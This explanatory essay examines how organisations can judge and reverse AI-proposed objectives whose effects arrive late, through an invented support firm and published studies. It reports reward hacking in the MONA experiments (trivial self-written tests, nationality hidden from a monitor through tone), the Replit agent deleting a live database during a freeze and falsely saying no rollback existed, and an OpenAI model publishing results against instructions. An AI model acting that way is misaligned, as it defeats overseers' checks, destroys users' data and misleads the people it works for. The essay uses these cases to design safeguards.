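# Adopting objectives proposed by AI when their effects appear late

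## What an AI-proposed objective is and why evidence about it comes late

An AI-proposed objective is a goal, target, metric or reward function that an AI system suggests and that an organisation may adopt. A reward function is the score that a training process pushes an AI system to raise. For example, a customer-support system might suggest a new measure of good service, or a model that helps with research might suggest a new score for training its successor. The organisation can often see within days what such an objective saves, but it may take months to learn whether the objective benefits customers or the business. Delayed evidence is information about an adopted objective's effects that arrives well after the organisation decided to adopt it.

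*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal as a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. It distinguishes the entity that sets goals from the system that entity deploys to reach them. With ordinary software, a firm sets the goal and the software pursues it. An AI-proposed objective blurs this distinction because the system that will pursue the goal also drafted it. The firm still sets its own goals as long as someone there can refuse the draft now and change the goal later. The paper counts the ability to set and reset goals among the conditions for being in control.

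### Actions, plans and objectives

A hypothetical software firm has 200,000 customers on yearly contracts. Renewals are spread evenly over the year, and 10% of customers cancel when theirs comes up. An AI agent answers support tickets, and the firm has so far judged the agent's work by customer satisfaction. The agent proposes that the firm instead use the share of tickets closed within 24 hours without a human. The change would save the firm $1.2 million a year, starting immediately.

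If the agent wrongly closes one ticket, that is a bad action. One customer goes without an answer, and a supervisor who notices can reopen the ticket. A plan is a sequence of actions an agent proposes in order to reach an objective. For example, the agent might propose to rewrite the help pages, then send billing questions to an automatic reply, then close any ticket that has had no activity for a day. A manager can read those steps and remove the third, but can't correct an objective this way because it doesn't list steps. The agent will choose thousands of actions and any number of plans to pursue the objective, most of which nobody has thought of when it is approved, and an error in the objective will bias all of them in the same direction.

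*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes goals as directing effort, guiding choices among courses of action and providing the standard for judging progress. In the invented firm, that standard is flawed because the new measure rises even when the agent closes a ticket without solving the problem. Closing tickets quickly was meant to help keep customers, and closing them unsolved can do the opposite. The paper uses a term from research on goal systems, counterfinality, for cases where actions that advance one objective impede another. Satisfaction scores might have exposed the conflict, but the proposal drops them as the target, so the firm may well stop checking them.

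### How far AI takes part in setting goals

The most detailed public figures come from AI companies describing their own research, and these companies are presumably well ahead of a typical support desk. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company's staff still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and they still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

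OpenAI also sorted the output of its coding agents by type of research work, using a taxonomy from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because goals take few words to state (the invented firm's new objective takes ten), so a count of text will always make them look small. The figures on human steering are more informative. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary.

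Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set out its own measures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The headline figure, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reported, was that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses a scale, also Epoch AI's, that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is level 4, at which the AI does most of the task itself from a general instruction, with a human supervising. A person still supplies the instruction, and the objective with it. The AI would identify the problem and determine what work it needs only at level 5, and Anthropic places none of its measured research there.

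According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that laboratories have no standard method for measuring how much of this work AI leads, and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

AI has taken over more of the execution of work than its direction. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing, according to a securities filing that Rai describes in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. METR, an outside evaluation organisation that studied the company from August to October, similarly found that researchers use the models mainly as assistants. It also found signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic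 acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

It is hard to say how reliable that check is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. More generally, *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the empirical information on automated AI research as depending almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

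These figures cover who does the work and who decides, but an AI system can also influence a goal by suggesting it. Molinaro and colleagues recommend that AI systems propose candidate goals, partly by inferring them from traces of people's work, and that people then shape and endorse them. This may catch objectives that people would miss, since Bond and colleagues found in 2008 that people often leave out objectives they later recognise as important. But Molinaro and colleagues also cite research in which AI systems shaped requirements in ways that users did not always recognise. A company could therefore report in good faith that people set its priorities, even though some of them began as a model's suggestions.

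More such suggestions seem likely. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans* describes a system that could generate research questions with less human supervision.

### Four causes of delay

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about 1.9 times as fast as they did before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as Diario Popular reports. Faster AI research does not make customers decide any sooner, because a yearly contract still lasts a year.

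Delayed results already make it harder to correct an AI on a single piece of work, and the results of adopting an objective can take a hundred times longer to appear. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to write specifications for a long project, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. People usually correct an AI by trying a prompt, looking at the result and adjusting. This is impractical when results take hours or days, so the participants tried to foresee ambiguities and errors instead. They never ran the specifications, so the study cannot show whether this would have worked.

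Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and they list lagging indicators as one way sensing can fail. An indicator of an objective's effects can lag for at least four reasons, all of which could apply to the invented firm.

The outcome itself may take a long time to happen. The firm's customers can leave only at renewal, and about 16,700 renewals come up each month. Three months after adoption, the firm has saved $300,000, but only 50,000 of its 200,000 customers have had a chance to leave. Those 50,000 decided after a contract year that ran mostly under the old objective. The first customers to have spent a full year under the new one renew twelve months after adoption.

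Evidence also comes late because some harms are rare. Suppose the agent sometimes closes reports of stolen accounts as routine password questions, and these mistakes seriously harm one customer in 100,000 each year. Across all 200,000 customers, that is an expected two cases a year, or 0.5 in the first three months. The chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−0.5), about 61%. A first quarter with no cases is therefore poor evidence that the harm does not exist, even if the new objective applies to every customer.

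Small effects can also accumulate. One curt reply seldom loses a customer, but a year of them might. Suppose a full year under the new objective raises a customer's chance of cancelling from 10% to 11%, and the effect builds evenly month by month. Customers whose renewal comes due after three months would then cancel at a rate of 10.25%. If 16,700 customers are due that month, about 42 more than the usual 1,670 would cancel. But the monthly count has a standard deviation of about 39 from chance alone (√(16,700 × 0.1 × 0.9)), so nobody could detect the increase from that month's figure.

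The savings are visible from the first month. By the twelfth, the surplus in lost customers has grown to 167 a month and is clear. At that rate the firm loses about 2,000 extra customers a year. The $1.2 million saving comes to $600 for each of them, so the objective loses money if a customer is worth more than that.

The last cause is that people report early harm late. The agent may give a customer wrong billing advice in the first week, and the customer's accountant may not find the mistake until the end of the year. Until then it is unseen harm, which is harm the objective has already caused but that is not yet visible in the data. This objective probably makes the problem worse, because customers lose the obvious place to complain once the agent closes their tickets.

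OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure only after it had happened, though this case did not involve an AI-proposed objective. After the discovery, on 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with significant additional restrictions. These measures could limit further damage but came too late to prevent the compromise.

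The causes call for different precautions because stopping helps more with some than with others. If the invented firm adopts the objective in January and restores the old one in March, a customer due to renew in November has had only a few weeks of poor service and may well stay. But the wrong billing advice from January remains wrong until someone finds and corrects it. Lasting harm is harm that continues or arrives after the old objective is restored. A firm that has not yet seen a harm can easily underestimate how much of it will last.

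### Separating the objective's effect from other causes

Waiting alone does not show what effect the objective had. If cancellations reach 11% after a year, the cause could as easily be a price rise or a new competitor as the agent's behaviour.

In a randomised comparison, the firm assigns customers at random to the new objective or the old one, and those who stay on the old one are called the holdback group. The two groups differ at the start only by chance, and prices, seasons and competitors affect both alike, so a later gap in cancellations too large for chance to explain is evidence of what the objective did. Randomisation deals with rival explanations but does not shorten the delay, because customers in both groups still renew on their own dates.

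The firm has options between adopting the objective without evidence of its effects and waiting a year. It can watch a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. It can introduce the objective in stages, which are periods when the objective applies to a fixed share of users, cases or budget. Between stages it can schedule a checkpoint, where it decides whether to expand, hold, change or withdraw the objective. Before adoption, it can also write down a stop condition, a result that triggers a pause or withdrawal, so that nobody has to argue about the threshold once the savings start.

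These arrangements protect the firm only if it can return to its earlier state. Adoption is reversible when the firm has made sure it can restore that state at a known cost and within a known time. The invented firm would have to at least keep running the satisfaction survey and keep enough support staff to take the tickets back. Where nobody can undo an effect, the firm may still be able to offset it with a compensating action, such as a refund for the customer who followed the wrong billing advice.

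## Judging the proposal before anything is adopted

Before the firm plans stages or stop conditions, someone has to read the proposal and decide whether it deserves a trial. A reader can catch some errors with little effort, such as a way for the agent to raise its score by closing unsolved tickets. But the reader cannot tell from the proposal how often the agent will do this, or how many customers will leave because of it.

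Reviewers catch more if they look for facts outside the proposal. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a fabricated reference in a scientific paper, which can look the same on the page as a real one until someone searches the literature. They also prove, more generally, that if two runs of an AI system leave identical records but only one has drifted from its goal, a monitor that reads only the record must give both the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

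A written proposal has a similar limitation. The support agent could have written the same document whether its objective would leave cancellations at 10% or raise them to 11%, so ten managers who read only that document could hardly predict the outcome better than one manager could.

### How well ratings on paper predict results

Two linked studies compared experts' opinions of research ideas on paper with their opinions of the results. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model far behind current systems.

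Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 language-technology researchers to each propose one new way to prompt a language model. An AI agent generated 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, and the study used 49 from the top of the agent's ranking and another 49 that one of the three authors picked by hand. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide who wrote them. The 79 expert reviewers scored the agent's top-ranked ideas higher than the human ones for novelty (5.64 against 4.84 out of 10) and slightly lower for feasibility, though chance could explain the difference in feasibility.

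The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split them randomly into two halves, let one half choose the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked how often the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same test gave 71.9% for submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers see finished experiments. The ideas' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting reviewers found them (0.85) but barely with how feasible reviewers thought they were (0.10).

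Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. They gave each researcher a random idea from a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

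| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four scores and lost their lead. They ended up below the human ideas, but with one data point per idea that difference is not statistically significant, so it remains unclear whether they were actually worse. Scores on paper were also a poor guide to which ideas would do well. For overall quality, the correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones, although both figures are imprecise with so few ideas.

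Some of the fall may be due to luck. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness, while the AI ideas in the original study averaged about 5.5. If they scored higher only because their reviewers happened to be generous, their scores would have dropped the second time anyway. But that would explain only about half a point of the 1.9-point fall.

A more important reason is probably that people who review a proposal tend to assume it will work. One reviewer wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had worked. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

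The AI ideas also called for more than the researchers could deliver. Six of them included having human experts check the outputs, and the researchers replaced all six checks with automatic scoring to save time and money. Reviewers had praised one of those checks. Removing the six projects did not change the result, so the replaced checks explain only a little of the drop.

We can infer little about business objectives from the size of the drop, because they differ from prompting research in most respects. But their reviewers probably make the same assumption of success. A manager who reads the support proposal can easily picture most customers getting an answer within a day and forget to ask whether the answer will be right. It helps to have each reviewer write down separate estimates of how good the objective would be if it worked and how likely it is to work. Reviewers should also check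 most carefully whatever reassures them most. For example, if the agent promises that specialists will audit a sample of closed tickets, someone should find out which specialists and who will pay them.

A second AI system may not review proposals reliably. The best of the AI judges that Si and colleagues tried agreed with the human reviewers 53.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Newer models may do better, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) still reports that AI judges vary substantially between tasks and need validation against human ratings. A firm could test an AI reviewer on the firm's past proposals, provided the firm already knows how they turned out and the model has had no access to the outcomes.

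### An AI manager that set sales targets

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a rare public case of an AI system setting targets for a real business. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because it sold items below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. An employee questioned offering a staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Anthropic reported that Claudius announced it would get rid of discount codes but was offering them again within days.

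For the second phase, the company added an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which gave Claudius targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. One message set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, banned prices with a margin under 50%, and required the manager's approval for every financial decision.

Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But the manager also tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, so anyone who looked only at discounts and giveaways would have wrongly called it a success. A 25% discount on a $20 item costs a shop $5, whereas a refund costs the full $20, and a rule about margins does nothing to limit refunds.

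The shop recovered, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports steady weekly profits from October 2025. Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager. It gives much of the credit to procedures, above all a requirement that Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also credits better tools, such as an inventory system that always showed what the shop had paid for each item, and a separate agent that handled custom merchandise.

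This is the company's judgement, not the result of a controlled comparison. Anthropic upgraded the models and changed the tools and instructions over the same months, and there was no second shop without the manager. Even the fall in discounts is hard to attribute to the manager, because staff were getting tired of asking for them.

The case still suggests two checks on a proposed target. One is to list the other ways an agent could lose the same money or do the same damage. For the support firm, the list would include closing unsolved tickets, splitting one problem into several easy tickets, and discouraging customers from writing in.

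The other is to use a reviewer that differs from the proposer. Anthropic notes that the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. When an employee suggested a contract to fix the January price of onions in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

### Two answers to late consequences

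Researchers who train AI systems face a small-scale version of the firm's problem, because they must reward an action before they know all its effects. To deal with this, one method from 2025 relies on a person's foresight and ignores the outcome, while another shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they judge the action.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which training pushes a system towards whatever earns the most reward over a whole task. At each step i, it favours the action with the highest value of

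r_i + E[γ·r_(i+1) + γ²·r_(i+2) + …]

Here r_i is the reward for the current step, E is the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The later terms give the system a reason to plan, but also a reason to use an early step to set up a reward it doesn't deserve. MONA removes them and trains each step on

r_i + A_i

where A_i is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the step leads to. The system can still learn long strategies, but only ones that make sense to the overseer.

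In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and part of its reward depended on passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on tests it had not written. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards and wrote better programs.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor did not detect this. With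 MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

The researchers then had a frozen copy of a model finish the loan task and used the result as the approval score instead, and the hidden signalling came back. MONA therefore works only if the approval stays independent of outcomes, although the overseer's foresight doesn't have to be perfect. In a simpler simulated task, the researchers added a lot of noise to the approval and still found settings that performed well without cheating.

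MONA's main drawback is that the system won't learn good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would struggle to produce a move like that. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only a single step, or remove the system's incentive to mislead the overseer. The researchers advised against using it on the systems of early 2025 because they considered the risks too small to justify the loss of performance.

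In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) worry more about the overseer's foresight. When people rate a chatbot's advice straight after a conversation, they partly rate their own expectations, which the chatbot can inflate. In their method, before anyone rates the advice, a real or simulated user acts on it, for example by buying a television. A language model then simulates the consequence, such as whether the television has the resolution the user needed. The simulator can work without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that this protection holds even if the simulator makes mistakes.

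Two hundred people tried the resulting chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Right after the conversation, they rated the two about the same, with 3.74 out of 5 for the conventionally trained chatbot and 3.69 for the one trained on simulated consequences. After they learned whether their purchase met their requirements, the ratings were 2.65 for the conventional chatbot and 3.71 for the other. The regret rate, which is how often people chose to return their purchase, was 64% with the conventional chatbot and 23% with the other.

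Liang and colleagues also scored each decision. Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. The average score was −0.16 with conventional training and 0.43 with theirs.

This approach requires a believable simulation, which is easy enough to build for the resolution of a television. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may be inadequate for long processes with many stages, and a year of someone's dealings with a support desk is one of those. Farquhar and colleagues make the more basic objection that training can again reward schemes nobody understands if overseers approve a step because of how things turn out when the AI carries on in a simulation.

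The choice between the methods depends on whether the AI can more easily influence the reviewer's expectations or the outcome that someone will measure. The support agent can influence both, because it writes the case for the objective and decides when to mark a ticket closed. Neither study tested objectives for an organisation, so what follows is an analogy.

The firm can borrow from MONA by approving the objective only if a manager can explain, without the agent's help, why a higher score should keep customers. The firm will sometimes turn down a good objective because nobody can explain it. It can also borrow from RLHS by having someone who has not read the agent's argument go through 200 old tickets and write what would probably have happened to each customer under the new objective. Reviewers would read these accounts before giving their opinion. At 15 minutes a ticket, the exercise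 would take 50 hours.

### Separating the goal from the plan and comparing it with rivals

The agent's proposal combines an objective with a plan, and the firm should judge them separately. The plan's first step, better help pages, would be worth taking under the current objective too, so any savings from it are no reason to change the objective, and the agent should exclude them from its $1.2 million estimate. The last step, closing inactive tickets, looks attractive mainly because the new measure rewards it, which is a reason to distrust both the step and the measure.

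The firm should then compare the proposed objective with the current one and with at least one rival. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) includes "branch and compare goals" among its suggested design patterns for AI systems. The paper illustrates its approach with hypothetical cases and does not claim to show that it works. Simple arithmetic, however, shows why it matters to include a rival.

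Suppose the invented firm loses $900 when a customer leaves, and someone suggests a stricter measure that counts a ticket only if the customer does not raise the same problem again within 14 days. The agent would have to pass more tickets to humans, so the firm would save $0.9 million a year instead of $1.2 million. The firm fears that poor service will raise cancellations from 10% to 11% under the agent's measure, but only to 10.2% under the stricter one.

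| Objective | Yearly gain if cancellations stay at 10% | Yearly gain if the feared harm happens |
|---|---|---|
| Current (customer satisfaction) | $0 | $0 |
| Proposed (closed within 24 hours without a human) | $1.2 million | −$0.6 million |
| Rival (as proposed, with no repeat contact within 14 days) | $0.9 million | $0.54 million |

Let p be the chance of the feared harm, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same for both new measures. The proposed objective is then worth 1.2 − 1.8p million dollars a year on average, and the rival is worth 0.9 − 0.36p. The proposal beats the current objective if p is below 67%, but it beats the rival only if p is below 21%. A manager who compared it only with the current objective could put the chance of harm at 50% and still approve it, without learning that a better option existed.

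The proposing agent may not be the best source of alternatives to its own proposal. The agent in Si and colleagues' 2024 study generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. A list of ten alternatives from the support agent might likewise contain only two or three distinct ones. People who answer tickets could write down their own suggestions before they see the agent's.

### Who may change the objective

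An AI system can draft an objective and help to check it, but a person or institution must be responsible for adopting it. Li and colleagues use the term "principal" for whoever may set or revise a system's goal. They argue that authority over the goal must remain traceable to people, even when those people delegate the checking. They cite a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could travel first and claim a reduced fare afterward. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected this argument.

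Zhu and colleagues write that an accountable person needs relevant evidence, the authority to decide and opportunities to respond. Someone who is named as accountable but has no real control may end up taking the blame for the system's failures.

In the invented firm, the head of support is a poor choice because the savings would go to her budget, while the lost renewals would count against someone else's. The operations director is responsible for both, so he should decide, with a named deputy for when he is away. He should also decide how terms are defined, because if the agent could redefine "closed" to include tickets that are waiting for a customer's reply, it could change its objective while the wording stayed the same.

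The agent also shouldn't decide who has this authority. During a vote on a name for the AI manager in Project Vend, staff persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had won, and it announced him as the actual chief executive. The people running the experiment had to take back control. The support firm should keep its list of authorised people somewhere the agent can't edit.

### The adoption record

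An adoption record is a short document, written before adoption, that states what the organisation is adopting, what it expects to happen and what would make it stop. Si and colleagues could measure the drop in scores only because they had kept the scores given before anyone carried out the ideas. A firm without written predictions can't compare its results with what it expected, and once the savings arrive, its staff may well believe they had expected whatever happened.

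Each prediction needs a number, a date and a name, and the agent's predictions should be recorded separately from the staff's. The firm should take the figures from data the agent can't change, since agents sometimes fabricate reports. The invented firm's record might look like this.

| Entry | What the firm writes |
|---|---|
| Objective | Share of tickets closed within 24 hours without a human. A ticket that is waiting for a customer's reply does not count as closed. |
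| Purpose | Cut support costs without losing customers. |
| Current objective | Customer satisfaction. The monthly survey continues. |
| Rival | The same share, counting only tickets with no repeat contact within 14 days. Better than the proposal if the chance of harm is above 21%. |
| Authority | The operations director, or his deputy when he is away. Either can restore the old objective without further approval. |
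| Start date | 4 January 2027 |
| Predicted savings | Agent: $300,000 by the end of March 2027. |
| Predicted repeat contacts | Head of support: at most 9% of closed tickets by the end of March 2027, compared with 8% now. |
| Predicted cancellations | For customers who renew in January 2028 after a full year. Agent: 10%. Operations director: a 15% chance of 11%, otherwise 10%. |
| Conditions for a pause | Repeat contacts exceed 12% for two weeks in a row, or the agent closes one report of a stolen account as a password question. |
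| Condition for withdrawal | After a full year, cancellations are more than 0.67 percentage points above those in the holdback group. |
| Data | Billing system and ticket log. The agent can read both but can't edit them. |
| Cost and time to restore the old objective | Not yet known |

The limit for withdrawal is based on the value of a customer. At $900 each, the $1.2 million saving covers the loss of 1,333 customers a year, or 0.67% of 200,000. But this condition can't trigger before January 2028, when a harmful objective would already have been driving customers away for a year. The conditions for a pause are meant to catch harm sooner, though they are less reliable because customers might raise a problem again and still renew.

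The director's 15% is a guess, and it isn't far below the 21% at which the rival becomes the better choice. Writing the guess down lets others challenge it now and lets him revise it when evidence arrives. If he later puts the chance at 25%, he should switch to the rival even if no stop condition has been met.

The last entry is still blank. Every stop condition depends on it, so the director should not sign until someone fills it in.

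## Finding out what could be undone

Changing the agent's target back might take ten minutes, but it wouldn't reverse what had happened under the new target. By then the agent would have closed thousands of tickets and given out billing advice, and the support staff it replaced might have found other jobs. Writing "ten minutes" in the blank entry for the cost and time of restoring the old objective would leave out these effects.

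*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends judging an undo by its consequences instead of by the command that carries it out. For example, restoring a file doesn't retract a software release that already includes it. The firm should therefore start by listing the effects. For each thing the agent will do differently, it can ask who will notice and what they will probably do next. The list should also include whatever the firm will stop doing, which is easy to forget. If the satisfaction survey lapses for three months, the firm can't go back and ask customers how they felt during that time.

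### Four kinds of effect

Shi and DiFranzo sort effects into reversible, compensable, pausable and irreversible. Pausing prevents further effects but doesn't undo those that have already happened, so the "pausable" category is little help in planning a reversal. Separating cheap reversals from expensive ones is more useful, because a firm may put off an expensive one until it is too late.

| Kind of effect | What the firm can do about it | Example |
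|---|---|---|
| Restorable exactly | Return to the earlier state at almost no cost | The agent's target |
| Restorable at a cost | Return to the earlier state with money or time | A support team that has moved to other work |
| Only compensable | Offset the effect with something else | A customer paid a penalty after following wrong advice |
| Permanent | Prevent it from happening again | A thief has read a customer's private files |

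Effects can move down this table as time passes and they become harder to reverse. Staff on loan to another department can return next week, but if they leave the company, the firm has to recruit replacements. The list should therefore record how long each effect can be reversed before doing so becomes more expensive or impossible. It should also record the cost of reversal, who has the authority and access to carry it out, and whether anyone has rehearsed it, since the cost and time limit are guesses until someone has.

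### Snapshots and the Replit deletion

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment, which someone can load later. Taking snapshots is the usual way to make changes to data exactly reversible.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which according to SaaStr held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he was able to recover the data.

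The Stack pointed out that Replit's instructions already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. A Replit spokesperson said in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that the agent had hallucinated its answer and that the company now makes it search the documentation. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

The false claim could have led him to give up data that he was able to save. The opposite mistake might be worse, because a firm that wrongly believes it has a working rollback will take risks it would otherwise avoid. The agent that proposes an objective therefore shouldn't be the one to list what the firm can reverse. A member of staff should restore a test copy and time the restore.

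A false claim that data are lost can also become true if people believe it for long enough. Replit now keeps seven days of continuous history for a live database by default, and customers can choose anything from six hours to 28 days, depending on their plan. Under the default, someone who waited eight days to try a restore could not recover the deleted data without a separate backup. The rollback described in the 2025 instructions also no longer affects the live database, which users must now restore separately. A firm should therefore repeat its rehearsal whenever the software changes.

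Snapshots work best for mistakes that someone notices quickly. If the support firm discovered in June that the agent had been closing the wrong tickets since January, loading January's database would also erase five months of genuine customer records. To reopen those tickets and keep everything else, the firm would need a way to reverse individual changes. In IT Brew, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC suggested doing this with an "undo file" that records, for each change, the original state or the exact operation that would restore it.

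### Publication and drafts held for release

Restoring a snapshot cannot undo anything that has left the firm's own systems. For example, one of OpenAI's internal models was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model being trained. Its instructions were to post the result only on the company's internal Slack, but it posted the result publicly on GitHub.

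OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company closed the post quickly, but that several contestants had already seen it and used the method. Six successive record submissions, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite the post. One came from another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which found the post while the company Prime Intellect was testing the model on the contest.

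OpenAI later paused its model and then restored limited access with new safeguards, but neither step could remove the method from other people's work. The contestants gained a useful technique, so this publication may have done little harm, but a post containing customer records would have been just as permanent.

The firm can reduce this risk by having the agent draft messages and pages that go out only when a person releases them. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders, while agents can read data without asking. Reviewers should see the agent's reasons and the likely consequences, and a draft that nobody reviews in time should normally stay blocked. AWS also warns against sending everything to reviewers, because tired people approve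 without reading.

Suppose the support agent writes 2,000 billing replies a month and a reviewer needs three minutes for each. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours a month. At $40 an hour, that is $48,000 a year, or 4% of the expected saving.

The proposed objective counts only tickets closed without a human, so if billing replies go through a reviewer, the agent can raise its score by labelling billing questions as something else. The firm should leave billing tickets out of the measure and have a person check a sample of the labels.

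Reviewers would probably catch plainly wrong advice, but they would be much less likely to stop a thousand slightly curt replies, since each one looks acceptable by itself.

### Compensation and what people have already done

A compensating action, such as a refund for wrong billing advice, only helps customers the firm can find, so the firm has to be able to search its ticket log by the advice the agent gave. Devvret Rishi of the security company Rubrik told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own control are harder to undo.

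Restoring the old objective also doesn't undo what people did because of the new one, and some people will react only after the old one is back. Suppose a full year of the new objective would have raised a customer's chance of cancelling from 10% to 11%, and the support firm withdraws it after six months. All 200,000 customers have then had half a year of poorer service. If the effect doesn't fade, each customer's chance of cancelling rises by half a percentage point, and the firm loses about 1,000 more customers.

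Only about 290 of the 1,000 customers would have left by the withdrawal. The other 710 would cancel over the following year, while the agent was working under the old objective again. At $900 each, losing all 1,000 would cost the firm $900,000, and it would have saved $600,000. Better service might persuade some of the 710 to renew, but the firm can't count on it.

People may also come to depend on the new arrangement, and then withdrawing it does harm. OpenAI met this problem with GPT-4o, a language model that had been the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users.

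*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the protest hashtag #Keep4o from nine days that month. About 13% described relying on the model for work or other tasks, and about 27% described an attachment to it, often as a companion. One person called its loss without notice "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who were content with the change had little reason to use the hashtag, so the percentages don't show how common reliance or attachment was among all users.

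OpenAI brought the model back within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move tasks such as creative ideation to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company used their feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and gave users more control over the tone of replies. On 29 January 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

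It is hard to tell how much the extra six months helped. Use of GPT-4o had fallen, but that may be because it was no longer the default, and many people never change a default. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and concluded that a newer version does not necessarily replace what users had built around the old one. These posts also came from the protest hashtag.

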